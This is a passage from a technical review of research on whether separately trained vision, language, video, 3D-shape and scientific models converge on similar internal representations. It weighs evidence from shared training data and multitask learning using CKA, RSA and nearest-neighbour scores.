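| DOCCI: long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |

After null calibration, the DOCCI correlation was 0.66. The correlation was similar on ARC, at 0.73, but there was no significant relation on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that vision and language models share knowledge about the world, which MMLU and ARC depend on more than GSM8K's arithmetic does.

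The shortened captions still gave a correlation of 0.59, so length alone can't explain the difference between collections. Herbst and colleagues attribute it to clean and visually informative captions. This is plausible, but the collections also contain different pictures. The correlations are also imprecise. With 21 models, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.04 to 0.74 for a correlation of 0.46, and about 0.32 to 0.85 for one of 0.66. The evidence that agreement rises with capability on DOCCI is stronger than the evidence that caption quality strengthens this relation.

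General language ability may not be necessary for this level of agreement, and a model's training text can evidently matter as much as its capability. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model with 33 million parameters on the texts accompanying 50 million web images. It scored 0.125 on the 2024 benchmark, about as high as language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The same kind of model scored 0.034 when trained on captions from the photo site Flickr.

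### Where the two 2026 studies differ

The studies by Koepke and colleagues and by Herbst and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On WIT, Herbst and colleagues found a moderate correlation, which they consider consistent with the earlier results. Newer language models can fall below the earlier trend line while stronger ones still tend to agree more with vision models.

The choice of models matters too. Herbst and colleagues included older and weaker families such as BLOOMZ along with recent ones. Rising agreement among the weaker models could produce a clear correlation even if agreement had leveled off among the strongest. Koepke and colleagues were mainly interested in models that outperform the best one from the 2024 study, and leveling off would appear first in those stronger models.

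However, Koepke and colleagues tested the trend only with WIT's original captions, and their own results show how limiting these are. One pair of language models had an RSA of only 0.75 on the original captions, while language models reached 0.92 to 0.99 on captions that Gemini wrote for the same pictures. Captions that language models represent differently from one another are a poor basis for judging whether those models agree with a vision model.

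The disagreement is therefore about whether the strongest recent models would keep gaining on good captions. Neither study settles this, but comparing all 55 models on DOCCI and analyzing the strongest ones separately would come much closer.

Herbst and colleagues mostly looked for the nearest 1 percent among at most 1,024 pairs, which is a coarse comparison, so their results do not conflict with those of Koepke and colleagues about fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that stronger language models agree more with vision models at this coarse level. In their gallery of a million pairs, the trend disappeared when they compared the ten nearest neighbors but returned when they compared the nearest 1 percent. Better captions may restore the growth in coarse agreement, but nobody has shown that they produce growth in fine agreement.

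### The agreement that needs explaining

The 2024 score of 0.16 understates how much the models share at the level of the nearest 1 percent. Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short human-written captions. These scores came from pairing DINOv2 and DINOv3 with language models adapted for comparing texts. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, scored 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI, so separately trained models can equal it. But models of the same modality scored about 0.5, and a newer model trained on both modalities reached 0.41 on COCO and 0.45 on DOCCI.

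Vision and language models agree on more than a few broad divisions. Herbst and colleagues reduced the representations to their main directions of variation and found that about 100 directions, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models, were enough to preserve the neighbor score. With very few directions, the score collapsed. Koepke and colleagues found the highest RSA with three directions, which therefore capture the broadest layout but not everything the two modalities share.

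Separately trained vision and language models thus agree well on broad categories and on which categories are alike. They agree moderately on which 1 percent of items are nearest to a given item, and this agreement grows with capability over at least part of the range. They agree very little on which few items out of millions are nearest. An explanation based on shared world structure has to account for this limit too, since the world also determines which two cats look most alike. Shared training data could produce the same pattern if the text that language models are trained on describes what kind of thing is in a picture more often than its exact appearance.

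## Whether models of different modality learned from separate data

A vision model and a language model have no training items in common, like two models trained on disjoint halves of CIFAR-100, but their items can still be connected. For example, an encyclopedia article on cats usually has both a photograph and several paragraphs of text. If the vision model trains on the photograph and the language model trains on the text, both have learned from the same page.

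### What photographs and texts still have in common

Images and text are most closely connected when a picture is paired with its own caption, but even photographs and texts from unrelated sources reflect similar choices about what to record. People photograph and write about their pets, meals and holidays more often than the pipes under their sinks.

Choices about what to photograph and describe can make two models agree on something that isn't true of the world. In the contrastive learner that Huh and colleagues analyze, the inner product of two things' representations depends on the logarithm of how often the things occur together, relative to chance. Suppose people photograph and describe cats on sofas twice as often as these scenes would appear in a random sample of moments. If the scenes are a small share of all cat scenes and all sofa scenes, the logarithm rises by about $\log 2\approx0.69$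 in both models. The models then agree perfectly, but both overstate how closely cats go with sofas.

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that as models of any modality become more powerful, their representations converge toward the semantic structure of language. If so, two networks should be less alike when less human description connects their data.

### The displacement measure

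Shang and colleagues accept that fully independent training data are out of reach, but they argue that overlap can't explain all of the similarity they find. They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models using the directions between items. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are two models' representations of item $i$, the score for items $i$ and $j$ is

$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j)$$

Before computing the score, they reduced each representation to its 500 main directions, rescaled these to have equal variance, and found the rotation that best maps one model's representation onto the other's. They fitted these steps on 10,000 matched items and tested them on other items. The rescaling prevents a few high-variance directions from dominating the score, as they can with CKA. In simulated data where every direction had the same correlation between the two models, the score almost exactly equalled that correlation.

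| Models compared | Single items | Averages over all items of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Vision with vision | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Language with language | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Vision with language | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Shang and colleagues emphasize that these scores are higher than the cosines between the two models' positions for the same item, which average 0.19 for vision with language. Much of that difference probably comes from the method, because the researchers add each model's mean back before comparing positions, while the means cancel when one item is subtracted from another.

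They give three reasons why overlapping data can't be the whole explanation. First, vision and language models have almost no training items in common, but this doesn't address captions or shared pages. Second, untrained networks score near zero, which rules out architecture alone as the cause but not overlapping data. Third, similarity persists between models with very different training sets. For example, a large CLIP model trained on web pictures and a small masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, have a similarity score of 0.38. But both collections consist of photographs that people chose to take and share.

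The same paper includes a more informative comparison, made for another purpose. The vision model DINO, which learns without captions, has a similarity score of 0.306 with the language model Llama 3, while CLIP, which learns from captions, scores 0.311. So a vision model doesn't need to learn from captions to reach this level of similarity. But Llama 3 may have been trained on descriptions of the pictures DINO learned from.

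### Shared architecture

Models of different modality can still share an architecture, and most of the vision models in these comparisons are transformers, like the language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* suggests that a shared architecture could matter. It compares four language models from different companies. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process text in one direction only, while the part of FLAN-T5 that the study uses processes it in both directions.

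In the middle layers, CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the first three models but only 0.01 to 0.11 between them and FLAN-T5. By this measure, architecture type predicted similarity better than the company or its data. The neighbor scores largely overlapped, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the first three models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. The November 2026 revision calls the evidence from the neighbor score inconclusive.

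The CKA result is also doubtful. Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 scored about 0.01 after training but 0.81 to 0.82 with random weights, a gap the study attributes to a few very large activations in the trained models. FLAN-T5 is the only model of its type, and it learned with a different objective. The models come from different companies, but their training texts overlap.

The same study gives some evidence that the similarity comes from patterns in text. Words on related topics tended to be close together in most of the models, but synonyms were reliably close only in Mistral. We would expect this if the models had mainly learned which words occur together.

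### Controlling how much two modalities share

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, used artificial data to control how much information two modalities share. Nobody knows this amount for the training sets of released models, so those models can't show how similarity depends on it. Each artificial example has two views, which stand for the two modalities, and a label that depends on eight binary features. Some features appear in both views, and the rest are divided between them. The researchers trained a separate network on each view to predict the label, and varied the number of shared features from eight to zero.

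The simple model used earlier for shapes, digits and colors indicates what to expect. Suppose each network stores exactly the label's features that it can see, with equal weight. If $R$ features are shared and $U=8-R$ are not, each network sees $R+U/2$ of them when $U$ is even, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{R}{R+U/2}$$

| Shared features | Features in only one view | CKA in the simple model |
|---|---|---|
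| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |

The highest CKA between any two networks in the experiments also fell as their inputs shared fewer features. The last row shows that identical labels don't make networks alike if their inputs have nothing in common. Each network learns to predict the label from its own features, which are unrelated to the other network's.

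Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also transformed the second view by passing it through another network that preserved all its information. A deeper network trained on the transformed view could recover much of the lost similarity when the two views shared most of the relevant features, but extra depth hardly helped when they shared few. Networks can apparently overcome a difference in form between modalities only if the modalities have enough information in common.

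This design reverses the disjoint-sample experiments by reducing the structure that two training sets share while still training both networks on views of the same examples. It therefore shows that shared information limits similarity, but it doesn't test whether networks would become equally similar if they learned from different examples with the same structure.

The researchers found the same decline with real models when they deleted characters from Wikipedia captions and replaced pixels in the pictures with noise. But these models were already trained, so the deletions and noise changed only the probe set. They also made the inputs less like the models' training data, which could by itself lower the similarity between the models' representations.

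Another of their tests pairs pictures of handwritten digits with separately recorded spoken digits, so a picture and its recording share only the digit they represent. Similarity between the image and audio networks correlated with their accuracy at 0.94 and 0.97. This is strong evidence that separate recordings don't prevent convergence, but the shared task could explain all of the convergence. Both networks had to sort their inputs into the same ten classes, and good classifiers group inputs by class. The correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53 in four collections of video clips labeled for emotion, humor or sarcasm, where words, faces and voices each carry more information that the others lack.

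### Three-dimensional shapes

Shapes stored as points in space are further from language than photographs are. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network without labels on Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D models of objects. They compared these networks with text models, using shapes kept out of training and their machine-written captions. The shape networks had learned from neither photographs nor text, although people had chosen which objects to model.

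The highest CKA was 0.12, with CLIP's text model, which had learned to match captions with pictures. The same shape network scored 0.04 with RoBERTa, which learned only from text. Hadgi and colleagues contrast these scores with values of about 0.30 to 0.48 that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because those values are not corrected for width, which inflates CKA.

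The low scores also hide some agreement in a few directions. Hadgi and colleagues used 30,000 matched shapes and captions to find the 50 most correlated directions, then tried to match 500 new shapes with their captions:

| Text model | Correct matches, all directions | Correct matches, 50 shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 15.8% | 30.8% |
| RoBERTa | 7.8% | 23.2% |

Random matching would get 0.2 percent right. In the full representation, the shape nearest to a computer chip was a stack of squares, while in the shared directions, a sheep's nearest neighbors were other animals. So the shape networks had learned something about kinds of object, but this had little effect on how they arranged shapes overall.

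This fits the idea that human description makes models of different modalities alike. But the shape networks also had far less training data than the best vision models, and their objectives rewarded attention to geometry. Either difference could have lowered the similarity.

### Video

Video gives the opposite result. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared video and image models with language models on 1,024 ten-second YouTube clips, each with ten captions by different people. With one caption per clip, VideoMAEv2 had the highest neighbor score, although it was trained without any text, to reconstruct hidden parts of videos. It scored higher than DINOv2, even when DINOv2's representations were averaged over several frames.

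The scores rose much further when the language model received more captions. A curve that fits the results well is

$$\text{score}=S_\infty-C_f\,n_f^{-\alpha}-C_c\,n_c^{-\beta}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of frames, $n_c$ is the number of captions, and the other symbols are fitted constants. For VideoMAEv2, $S_\infty$ is about 0.41, $C_c$ is 0.13 and $\beta$ is 1.3. Having only one caption therefore costs 0.13, while having ten costs less than 0.01. With many frames and all ten captions, the measured score was close to 0.4.

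None of this involved further training, so much of the apparent difference between models comes from the probe set. More captions help partly because they supply more information, but Zhu and colleagues also found that splitting one long caption into ten short ones gave a higher score than the original.

VideoMAEv2 had no captions or labels to learn from, but its training data still overlapped in content with the language models' data, because people decide what to film and the web is full of text about the same activities. The result still shows that a model can come to resemble language models without learning from any text.

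Video and language models still treat the order of events differently. Zhu and colleagues used artificial clips with captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". The language models tended to place this caption closest to the one with the colors swapped, which has the opposite meaning. The video models ranked the related clips differently. Both kinds of data contained the order of events, so having this information was not enough to make the models organize it the same way.

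### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models offer a comparison with hardly any human description. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and symbols listing its atoms and bonds. Others, called interatomic potentials, take the positions of atoms in space and predict energies and forces.

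The string model Molformer learned from catalogs of molecules, while the Orb models learned from simulated crystals and other materials. They differ in input, objective and architecture, and probably share no training examples. Yet on QM9, a collection of very small molecules, their similarity exceeded the highest values reported between vision and language models, as measured by CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to near neighbors.

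This looks like the best case for shared world structure, because people's choices about what to photograph or describe could not easily produce it. The probe set also comes close to the ideal, where each state of the world has exactly one counterpart in each modality. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that a molecule's string contains nearly all the relevant information in its QM9 structure.

But the similarity may come from little more than the number of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen atoms in each molecule, since two models that encoded only these counts would have similar representations. Edamadaka and colleagues average each interatomic potential's representation over all the atoms, which probably makes the counts more prominent. General language models given the strings were about as similar to the interatomic potentials as the specialized string models were, so the similarity doesn't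 seem to depend on training in chemistry. Comparing only molecules with the same chemical formula would show whether the similarity extends beyond composition.

The Orb models had also not learned from small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues found that nearly all models gave similar representations of large molecules unlike those in the models' training data, and that these representations lacked important information. Models with the same architecture were most alike on these molecules, whereas on materials similar to the training data, models trained on the same dataset were most alike, even across architectures. High similarity on unfamiliar inputs can therefore mean that the models all fail to capture the same information.

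MACE-OFF raises the same concern. It was trained on small molecules and predicts QM9 energies accurately, but its representations have little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude from its worse performance on a broader test that it reached a poorer solution than the others. Its representations might instead differ because it is one of the few interatomic potentials trained on such molecules.

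Models of protein sequence and protein structure were nearly twice as similar as the best pairs for small molecules, but their training data are less separate. Several were trained on both sequences and structures, and the sequence collections probably include many of the proteins whose structures the other models were trained on. *From Plato to Aristotle* also notes that related proteins have similar sequences and structures because they share ancestry. It proposes measuring how much of the agreement a simple sequence comparison would reproduce, and calls for shuffled baselines for CKNNA. It describes the evidence on interatomic potentials as conflicting, since Li and Walsh (2026) compared single atoms instead of averages over whole structures.

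These results are evidence against language being the only source of convergence, because neither Molformer nor Orb learned from ordinary language. The results don't yet show that the two models have learned the same chemistry.

### Why the data cannot be completely separate

Training two models on data with nothing in common would not show which explanation is true, because we would expect no similarity either way. A vision model and a language model can both represent cats as similar to dogs only if the pictures and the text each contain evidence of that resemblance. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, this shared regularity is what the models learn, so removing it would leave them nothing in common to represent.

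The same limit applies to the probe set. If pictures $X$ and texts $Y$ are statistically independent, then $f(X)$ and $g(Y)$ are independent for any networks $f$ and $g$, so their true CKA is zero however well each network represents its own modality.

Bangachev and colleagues model an item's representation as a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as "furry" or "four-legged", plus random error. Two networks use different vectors and give the attributes different weights, but their representations agree because the item has the same attributes for both. If the two training sets had no attributes in common, only the random error and the differences in vectors and weights would remain.

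Researchers can train a vision model and a language model on data that reflect the same regularities in the world but come from different events, people and web pages. For example, the vision model could learn from pictures that cameras take at random times, and the language model from texts written before those pictures were taken. If the two models became as similar as models trained on web data, that would show that neither shared pages nor photographers' choices are necessary for the similarity.

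An easier test would use existing training sets. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, so the test should compare two groups of equally common things. Things in the first group would often be pictured and mentioned on the same page, and those in the second mostly on separate pages. Models should agree more about the first group if shared pages cause the similarity, and about equally on both if the structure of the world causes it.

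## Evidence that training on many tasks makes representations alike

Besides overlapping data, the ability to perform many different tasks may also make vision and language models alike. Strong models of both kinds have this ability, and Huh and colleagues argue that it pushes networks toward the same representation.

### Why more tasks should leave fewer solutions

Under Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks could rely on fur, wheels or the road in the background. If it must also name the cat's breed and judge its distance, many of those solutions fail. Huh and colleagues credit an earlier version of the idea to Cao and Yamins, whose contravariance principle is that hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones.

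They also count each of several common objectives as many tasks. Filling in hidden parts of a picture is a different problem for each hidden part, and predicting the next word is a different problem for each sentence. By this count, nearly all large models learn many tasks, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the number of tasks.

Part of the argument is certain. If $R(T)$ is the set of representations that suit a set of tasks $T$, then adding tasks to get a larger set $T'$ can only remove members:

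$$R(T')\subseteq R(T)\quad\text{if } T\subseteq T'$$

But adding a task may not shrink the set, because the task may depend only on things the network already represents. The remaining members can also differ greatly, since even networks with identical outputs can have dissimilar representations. Huh and colleagues recognize this and therefore add the premise that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

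Networks trained on different tasks may each have only a few suitable representations, but these could still differ from one network to another. The argument works for such networks only if their tasks depend on the same facts about the world.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by their neighbor scores on photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark were more alike. But the benchmark measures what a model can do after training, not how many tasks it trained on, and the strong models probably also learned from more pictures. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* describes experiments with ColorShapeDigit800K that were motivated by the lack of a direct test. In those experiments, however, as the networks' goals became more similar, they also became broader.

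Huh and colleagues exempt specialized systems because these may find a shortcut, or an effective representation "detached from reality", that takes fewer resources than modeling the world. They expect such shortcuts to matter more if energy or computing power becomes scarce.

### Locating a point from yes-or-no answers

A theorem by Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, gives conditions under which different tasks do depend on the same facts. In their setting, the state of the world is a list $x^*$ of $D$ hidden numbers, called latent variables. The network never sees them. At each of $t$ time steps, it receives a copy of $x^*$ with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, scrambled by a fixed function that loses no information. It then answers $N$ yes-or-no questions of the form

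$$\text{Is } c_i\cdot x^*>b_i\,?$$

Each question is whether the hidden point lies on one side of a flat boundary or the other. The unit vector $c_i$ gives the boundary's direction, and $b_i$ gives its offset.

The theorem requires some noise and directions $c_i$ that span all $D$ dimensions, which takes at least $D$ tasks. Under these conditions, any system that gives the correct probability for every answer must contain $\mu$, the best estimate of $x^*$, which is the average of the unscrambled observations.

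The proof works backward from the probabilities. Given the observations, the possible values of $x^*$ follow a normal distribution around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt t$ in every direction. The correct probability of a yes is therefore

$$\hat Y_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i\cdot\mu-b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt t}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting it gives

$$c_i\cdot\mu=b_i+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y_i)$$

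So a network's confidence in each answer reveals how far $\mu$ is from that boundary. With $N$ such equations and boundaries that span the space, only one $\mu$ fits. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to locating a phone from its distances to several cell towers. The scrambling makes no difference, because an ideal observer can undo it.

We can check this with two latent variables and two networks that have no task in common. Let $\sigma/\sqrt t=0.1$ and $\mu=(0.1,\,0.2)$.

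| Network | Question | Distance from the boundary | Correct probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is $x_1>0$? | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| A | Is $x_2>0$? | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| B | Is $x_1+x_2>0$? | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| B | Is $x_1-x_2>0$? | −0.07 | 0.24 |

Either network's two probabilities are enough to recover the point (0.1, 0.2), so both networks must contain the same two coordinates. Without noise, every correct probability would be 0 or 1, which would show which side of each boundary the point is on but not how far it is from the boundary.

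The theorem also implies that the network stores the estimate in a nearly linear form, so a linear readout can recover the latent variables. Output units usually apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. A sigmoid closely resembles $\Phi$ after rescaling, so the scores before the sigmoid are close to a linear function of $\mu$. The directions that represent different variables also become perpendicular when the boundaries are random and there are many more tasks than latent variables.

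### Tests of the theorem

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their inputs step by step, on a world with two latent variables. They fitted a linear readout of the variables on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median $r^2$ across five networks was 0.96, against 0.97 for a readout fitted on the whole space. In worlds with more latent variables, the readout worked badly when there were fewer tasks than variables. With transformers, it was almost perfect once there were as many tasks as variables, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

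The results also depended on noise and on how the two variables varied in the training data. Networks trained without noise did not form a map of the two variables, and networks trained with extra noise on 3 tasks did as well as others trained on 12. With 24 tasks, the readout worked even when the variables had a correlation of 0.97 during training, but it failed when they were perfectly correlated, because no task can then teach the network to tell them apart.

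It also matters whether the network performs its tasks together or one at a time. In one experiment, the network had to judge either which of two variables was larger or whether their sum was positive, and a cue indicated which judgment to make. These tasks span both dimensions, but the network solved them separately, in different parts of its representation, and the two variables could no longer be read from it. Each trial required only one answer, so the network never had to keep both variables at once.

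Vafidis and colleagues conclude that task diversity is the key factor in convergence. They also suggest that limits on energy could help convergence by removing activity that no task needs. Huh and colleagues instead expect such limits to favor shortcuts. Both could be right, because removing unneeded activity leaves the latent variables when a network's tasks span them, but leaves a shortcut when the tasks are narrow.

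### From readable variables to similar networks

Vafidis and colleagues measured whether latent variables can be read from a network, not whether two networks are alike. Their model can be extended to cover similarity. Suppose a layer contains only the scores for the network's tasks, and that the latent variables are independent with equal variance. Give each of two networks $N$ random tasks, with none in common. The covariation between one task in each network depends on the squared cosine between their directions, which averages $1/D$. Within a network, each task also covaries perfectly with itself. Putting these averages into the formula for CKA gives approximately

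$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{N^2/D}{N+N(N-1)/D}=\frac{N}{N+D-1}$$

| Tasks per network, with 5 latent variables | Approximate CKA | Can a linear readout recover all five? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | no |
| 2 | 0.33 | no |
| 5 | 0.56 | yes |
| 10 | 0.71 | yes |
| 50 | 0.93 | yes |

With five tasks each, both networks fully encode the latent variables, yet their CKA is only slightly above one half. Each network still gives more weight to the directions its own tasks emphasize, and this imbalance shrinks slowly as tasks are added. Two networks can therefore hold the same information without representing it very similarly. Real hidden layers can also store information that no task uses, which could raise or lower the CKA.

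### When extra tasks do not help

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already studied a similar setting with ordinary feedforward networks and no noise. The input mixed five latent variables in a much higher-dimensional space, and a random flat boundary again defined each task. They trained ten networks for each number of tasks and examined the last layer before the output.

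A network trained on one task collapsed its representation onto a single line, keeping little more than the task required. With two tasks, the representation kept two dimensions. In general, the dominant part of the representation had about as many dimensions as there were tasks, up to the number of latent variables.

Johnston and Fusi call a representation abstract if a readout learned in one half of the latent space also works in the other half. With eight tasks, a classifier tested this way was more than 90 percent accurate. With nine, the $r^2$ for predicting a variable's exact value passed 0.8. The theorem by Vafidis and colleagues doesn't apply here because there is no noise. The networks still needed only a few more tasks than variables, plausibly because each extra boundary cuts the space into smaller regions, which locates the hidden point more precisely.

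The kind of task mattered as much as the number. Johnston and Fusi also divided the latent space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to one of two classes. The answers to one such task are almost useless for predicting the answers to another, and networks trained on 15 of them did not develop an abstract representation. More tasks therefore lead to a common representation only if the tasks share a structure that makes one compact representation useful for all of them.

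However, networks that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries kept a strongly abstract representation even when they also learned more than 45 unrelated grid tasks. Networks also passed 90 percent when each training example included the answer to only one task, though they needed 11 tasks instead of 8. These networks had a separate output for each task, unlike the cued network of Vafidis and colleagues.

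Johnston and Fusi also penalized activity in the representation, which roughly mimics a limit on energy. Far fewer units were active at a time, but the representation stayed almost as abstract. This somewhat supports the view that a network with many related tasks can save energy without losing the shared variables. It doesn't show what the same penalty would do to a specialist network.

### Varying the number of tasks in a fixed world

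Unlike these experiments, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) compares networks with one another. Small transformers learned to answer geometric questions about groups of cities, drawn from a set of 5,075 real ones. The seven tasks included the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, and whether two line segments cross. The models received each city only as a code, such as "c_0865", and never its coordinates.

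Park trained models on one, two or three tasks, with three random starts each, and averaged CKA over pairs of models with no task in common. This avoids the main problem with ColorShapeDigit800K, because each model learns more tasks while the compared models still share none. In the deeper layers, CKA rose clearly from one task to two and then leveled off at around 0.85. In an earlier layer, it kept rising with the third task.

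Models trained on a single task were often accurate but arranged the cities very differently. The distance model, which was the least similar to the others, formed thread-like shapes, while the angle model formed a smooth surface. This is surprising because the distances between all pairs of cities determine the whole map, apart from its position, its orientation and whether it is mirrored. Learning distances therefore requires nearly all the information about the world. If a second task still makes the representations more alike, it must affect how the network arranges that information, which the argument about spanning tasks doesn't explain.

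Park concludes that the diversity of tasks causes the convergence, and not just the quantity of data or the pressure to perform well. The single-task models are highly accurate, so poor training is an unlikely explanation. However, each task generates its own training text, so a model trained on two tasks also reads two kinds of text about each city, even though the underlying world is the same. Park calls the evidence partial because it covers only one architecture and one modality.

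Models trained on many tasks may share less than their CKA suggests. In a further experiment, Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using questions from one or two tasks at a time. After learning angles to the new cities, the model could use those cities in all the other tasks, but after learning distances, it could use them only for distances. When the model learned the new cities from two tasks, a readout fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much if one of the tasks was distance. Evidently the model still had ways of storing a city that served only one task, though its main representation looked like a map of the world.

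*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a smaller test in which the inputs do stay the same. Small networks with two inputs learned between one and six logic gates at once, and the researchers counted the different ways to interpret each trained network as computing its gates. The number fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not beyond that. This fits the idea that more tasks leave fewer possibilities. But the researchers counted interpretations within each network, and two networks that each have only one valid interpretation could still differ from each other.

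### Rich representations from a single target

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations* that networks trained on different narrow tasks can still learn similar representations, which suggests that similarity doesn't require training each network on many tasks. They used a 3D graphics program to make 1.3 million pictures of single objects from 117 categories, with random positions, poses and backgrounds. They then trained copies of the same convolutional network on these pictures, changing only the task, as with the Taskonomy networks.

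The next table gives their results for ResNet-50. The brain score is an encoding score averaged over four areas of the primate visual system, and the behavior score compares the network's choices in object recognition with those of primates.

| Training target | Outputs | Brain score | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.238 | 0.020 |
| Distance to the object | 1 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
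| Position in the picture | 2 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Distance, position and rotation | 9 | 0.405 | 0.143 |
| Object category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| All of these and object identity | 674 | 0.411 | 0.413 |

A network trained only to estimate distance achieved 93 percent of the gain in brain score that came from learning 117 categories, and adding hundreds of targets hardly changed the score. Behavior scores differ much more between networks. They come from the last layer before the output and test only object recognition, so they favor networks trained on categories. The brain score uses the best layer for each brain area, so it doesn't fall if a network discards information near the end.

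Networks with equal brain scores aren't necessarily alike, so Xie and colleagues also used CKA to compare their smaller networks, ResNet-18s, directly with each other. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different targets were often as similar as networks trained on the same target from different random starts. They diverged in the late layers, where the networks trained on rotation differed most.

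Early layers can be similar without any training, but these networks had also learned something in common. A linear readout could identify an object's category from the middle layers of a network trained only on spatial targets. It was about as accurate as a readout from a network trained on categories, and usually much more accurate than one from an untrained network.

### How a narrow goal can require broad knowledge

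A target can be a single number and still be hard to estimate from a picture. Xie and colleagues gave every object the same length along its longest side, so an object's apparent size is a good clue to its distance. But a bottle that points partly toward the camera looks shorter, just as a bottle farther away does. To tell these cases apart, a network trained to output only the distance also needs information about the bottle's shape and pose.

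Xie and colleagues tested whether variation in properties that networks aren't trained to predict has this effect. They trained networks on spatial targets using the same number of pictures, drawn from either one category or all 117. Category was easier to read from the middle layers of the networks trained on all 117. In a similar experiment, they either kept every object in the center or varied its position. Varying position made it easier to read from the middle layers, even in networks trained only on distance, rotation or category. In the last two layers of the category networks, though, position became harder to read, as one would expect if the networks used it and then discarded it.

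The variation also made networks more alike. Networks trained on other targets usually became more similar to the category networks in later layers when their training pictures included many categories, although rotation was an exception. The same happened with position.

This is good evidence that variation in the images matters, though perhaps not only for the reason the bottle example suggests. The test pictures contained all 117 categories, most of them new to a network trained on only one. Such a network might do poorly because the objects are unfamiliar, even if judging distance doesn't require knowing their categories. Xie and colleagues call their explanation partial and find it less obvious why a network that locates objects should learn the objects' categories.

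More varied images probably explain part of one result that seems to support training on many tasks. Among networks trained on 2 to 16 categories, brain scores rose with the number of categories. But each network saw only pictures from its own categories, so networks trained on more categories also saw more varied images. Networks trained on spatial targets also had higher brain scores when their pictures included more categories, even though their targets stayed the same.

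The brain results did not hold across all recordings. On five further sets of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, the spatial networks did significantly worse than the category networks on two and better on one. Those three sets used natural images, which these networks had never seen.

### What should happen as tasks are added

The studies make different predictions for an experiment that keeps the inputs fixed and adds one task at a time.

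| Basis for the prediction | After one task | As tasks are added |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Networks can differ widely | Similarity rises with each task that rules out more representations |
| Vafidis and colleagues | Only one combination of the latent variables is certain to be present | All are readable once the tasks span them; further tasks mainly make their directions perpendicular |
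| Johnston and Fusi | The last layer collapses onto a line | It gains about one dimension per task up to the number of variables; unrelated tasks do not help |
| Park | Accurate networks arrange the world differently | Most of the gain in similarity comes with the second task |
| Xie and colleagues | Middle layers are already rich and similar if the images vary enough | Brain scores barely change, and late layers keep more of what the new targets need |

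Much of the disagreement arises because the studies looked at different layers. Johnston and Fusi found the collapse just before the output, where Xie and colleagues also found that networks diverge. Adding tasks should therefore change the late layers most. In the middle layers, a single demanding task may already require most of what the other tasks would need.

The order of the tasks should also matter. Under the theorem, a new task adds information only if its boundary points in a direction that the earlier tasks' boundaries don't cover. Park's results suggest that a second task could increase similarity more if the first task were distances rather than angles. For Xie and colleagues' networks, the best first task would be one that depends on many other properties of the picture.

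Every prediction also depends on how much the inputs vary, because adding tasks cannot make up for variation that is missing from the images. If all the pictures showed the same kind of object in the center, adding category or position as a target would teach a network nothing, since the correct answer would never change. For the same reason, the 24 tasks failed to separate two perfectly correlated variables. More varied images can enrich what a network learns even from a single task.

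## Whether remaining similarity can be credited to breadth of goals

How much a new task adds to a network depends on what the network already had to learn and on how the things it learns about vary together. A made-up world with three variables is small enough to calculate this exactly, and it shows why no fixed percentage of the similarity between networks can be credited to breadth of goals.

### A world of three binary variables

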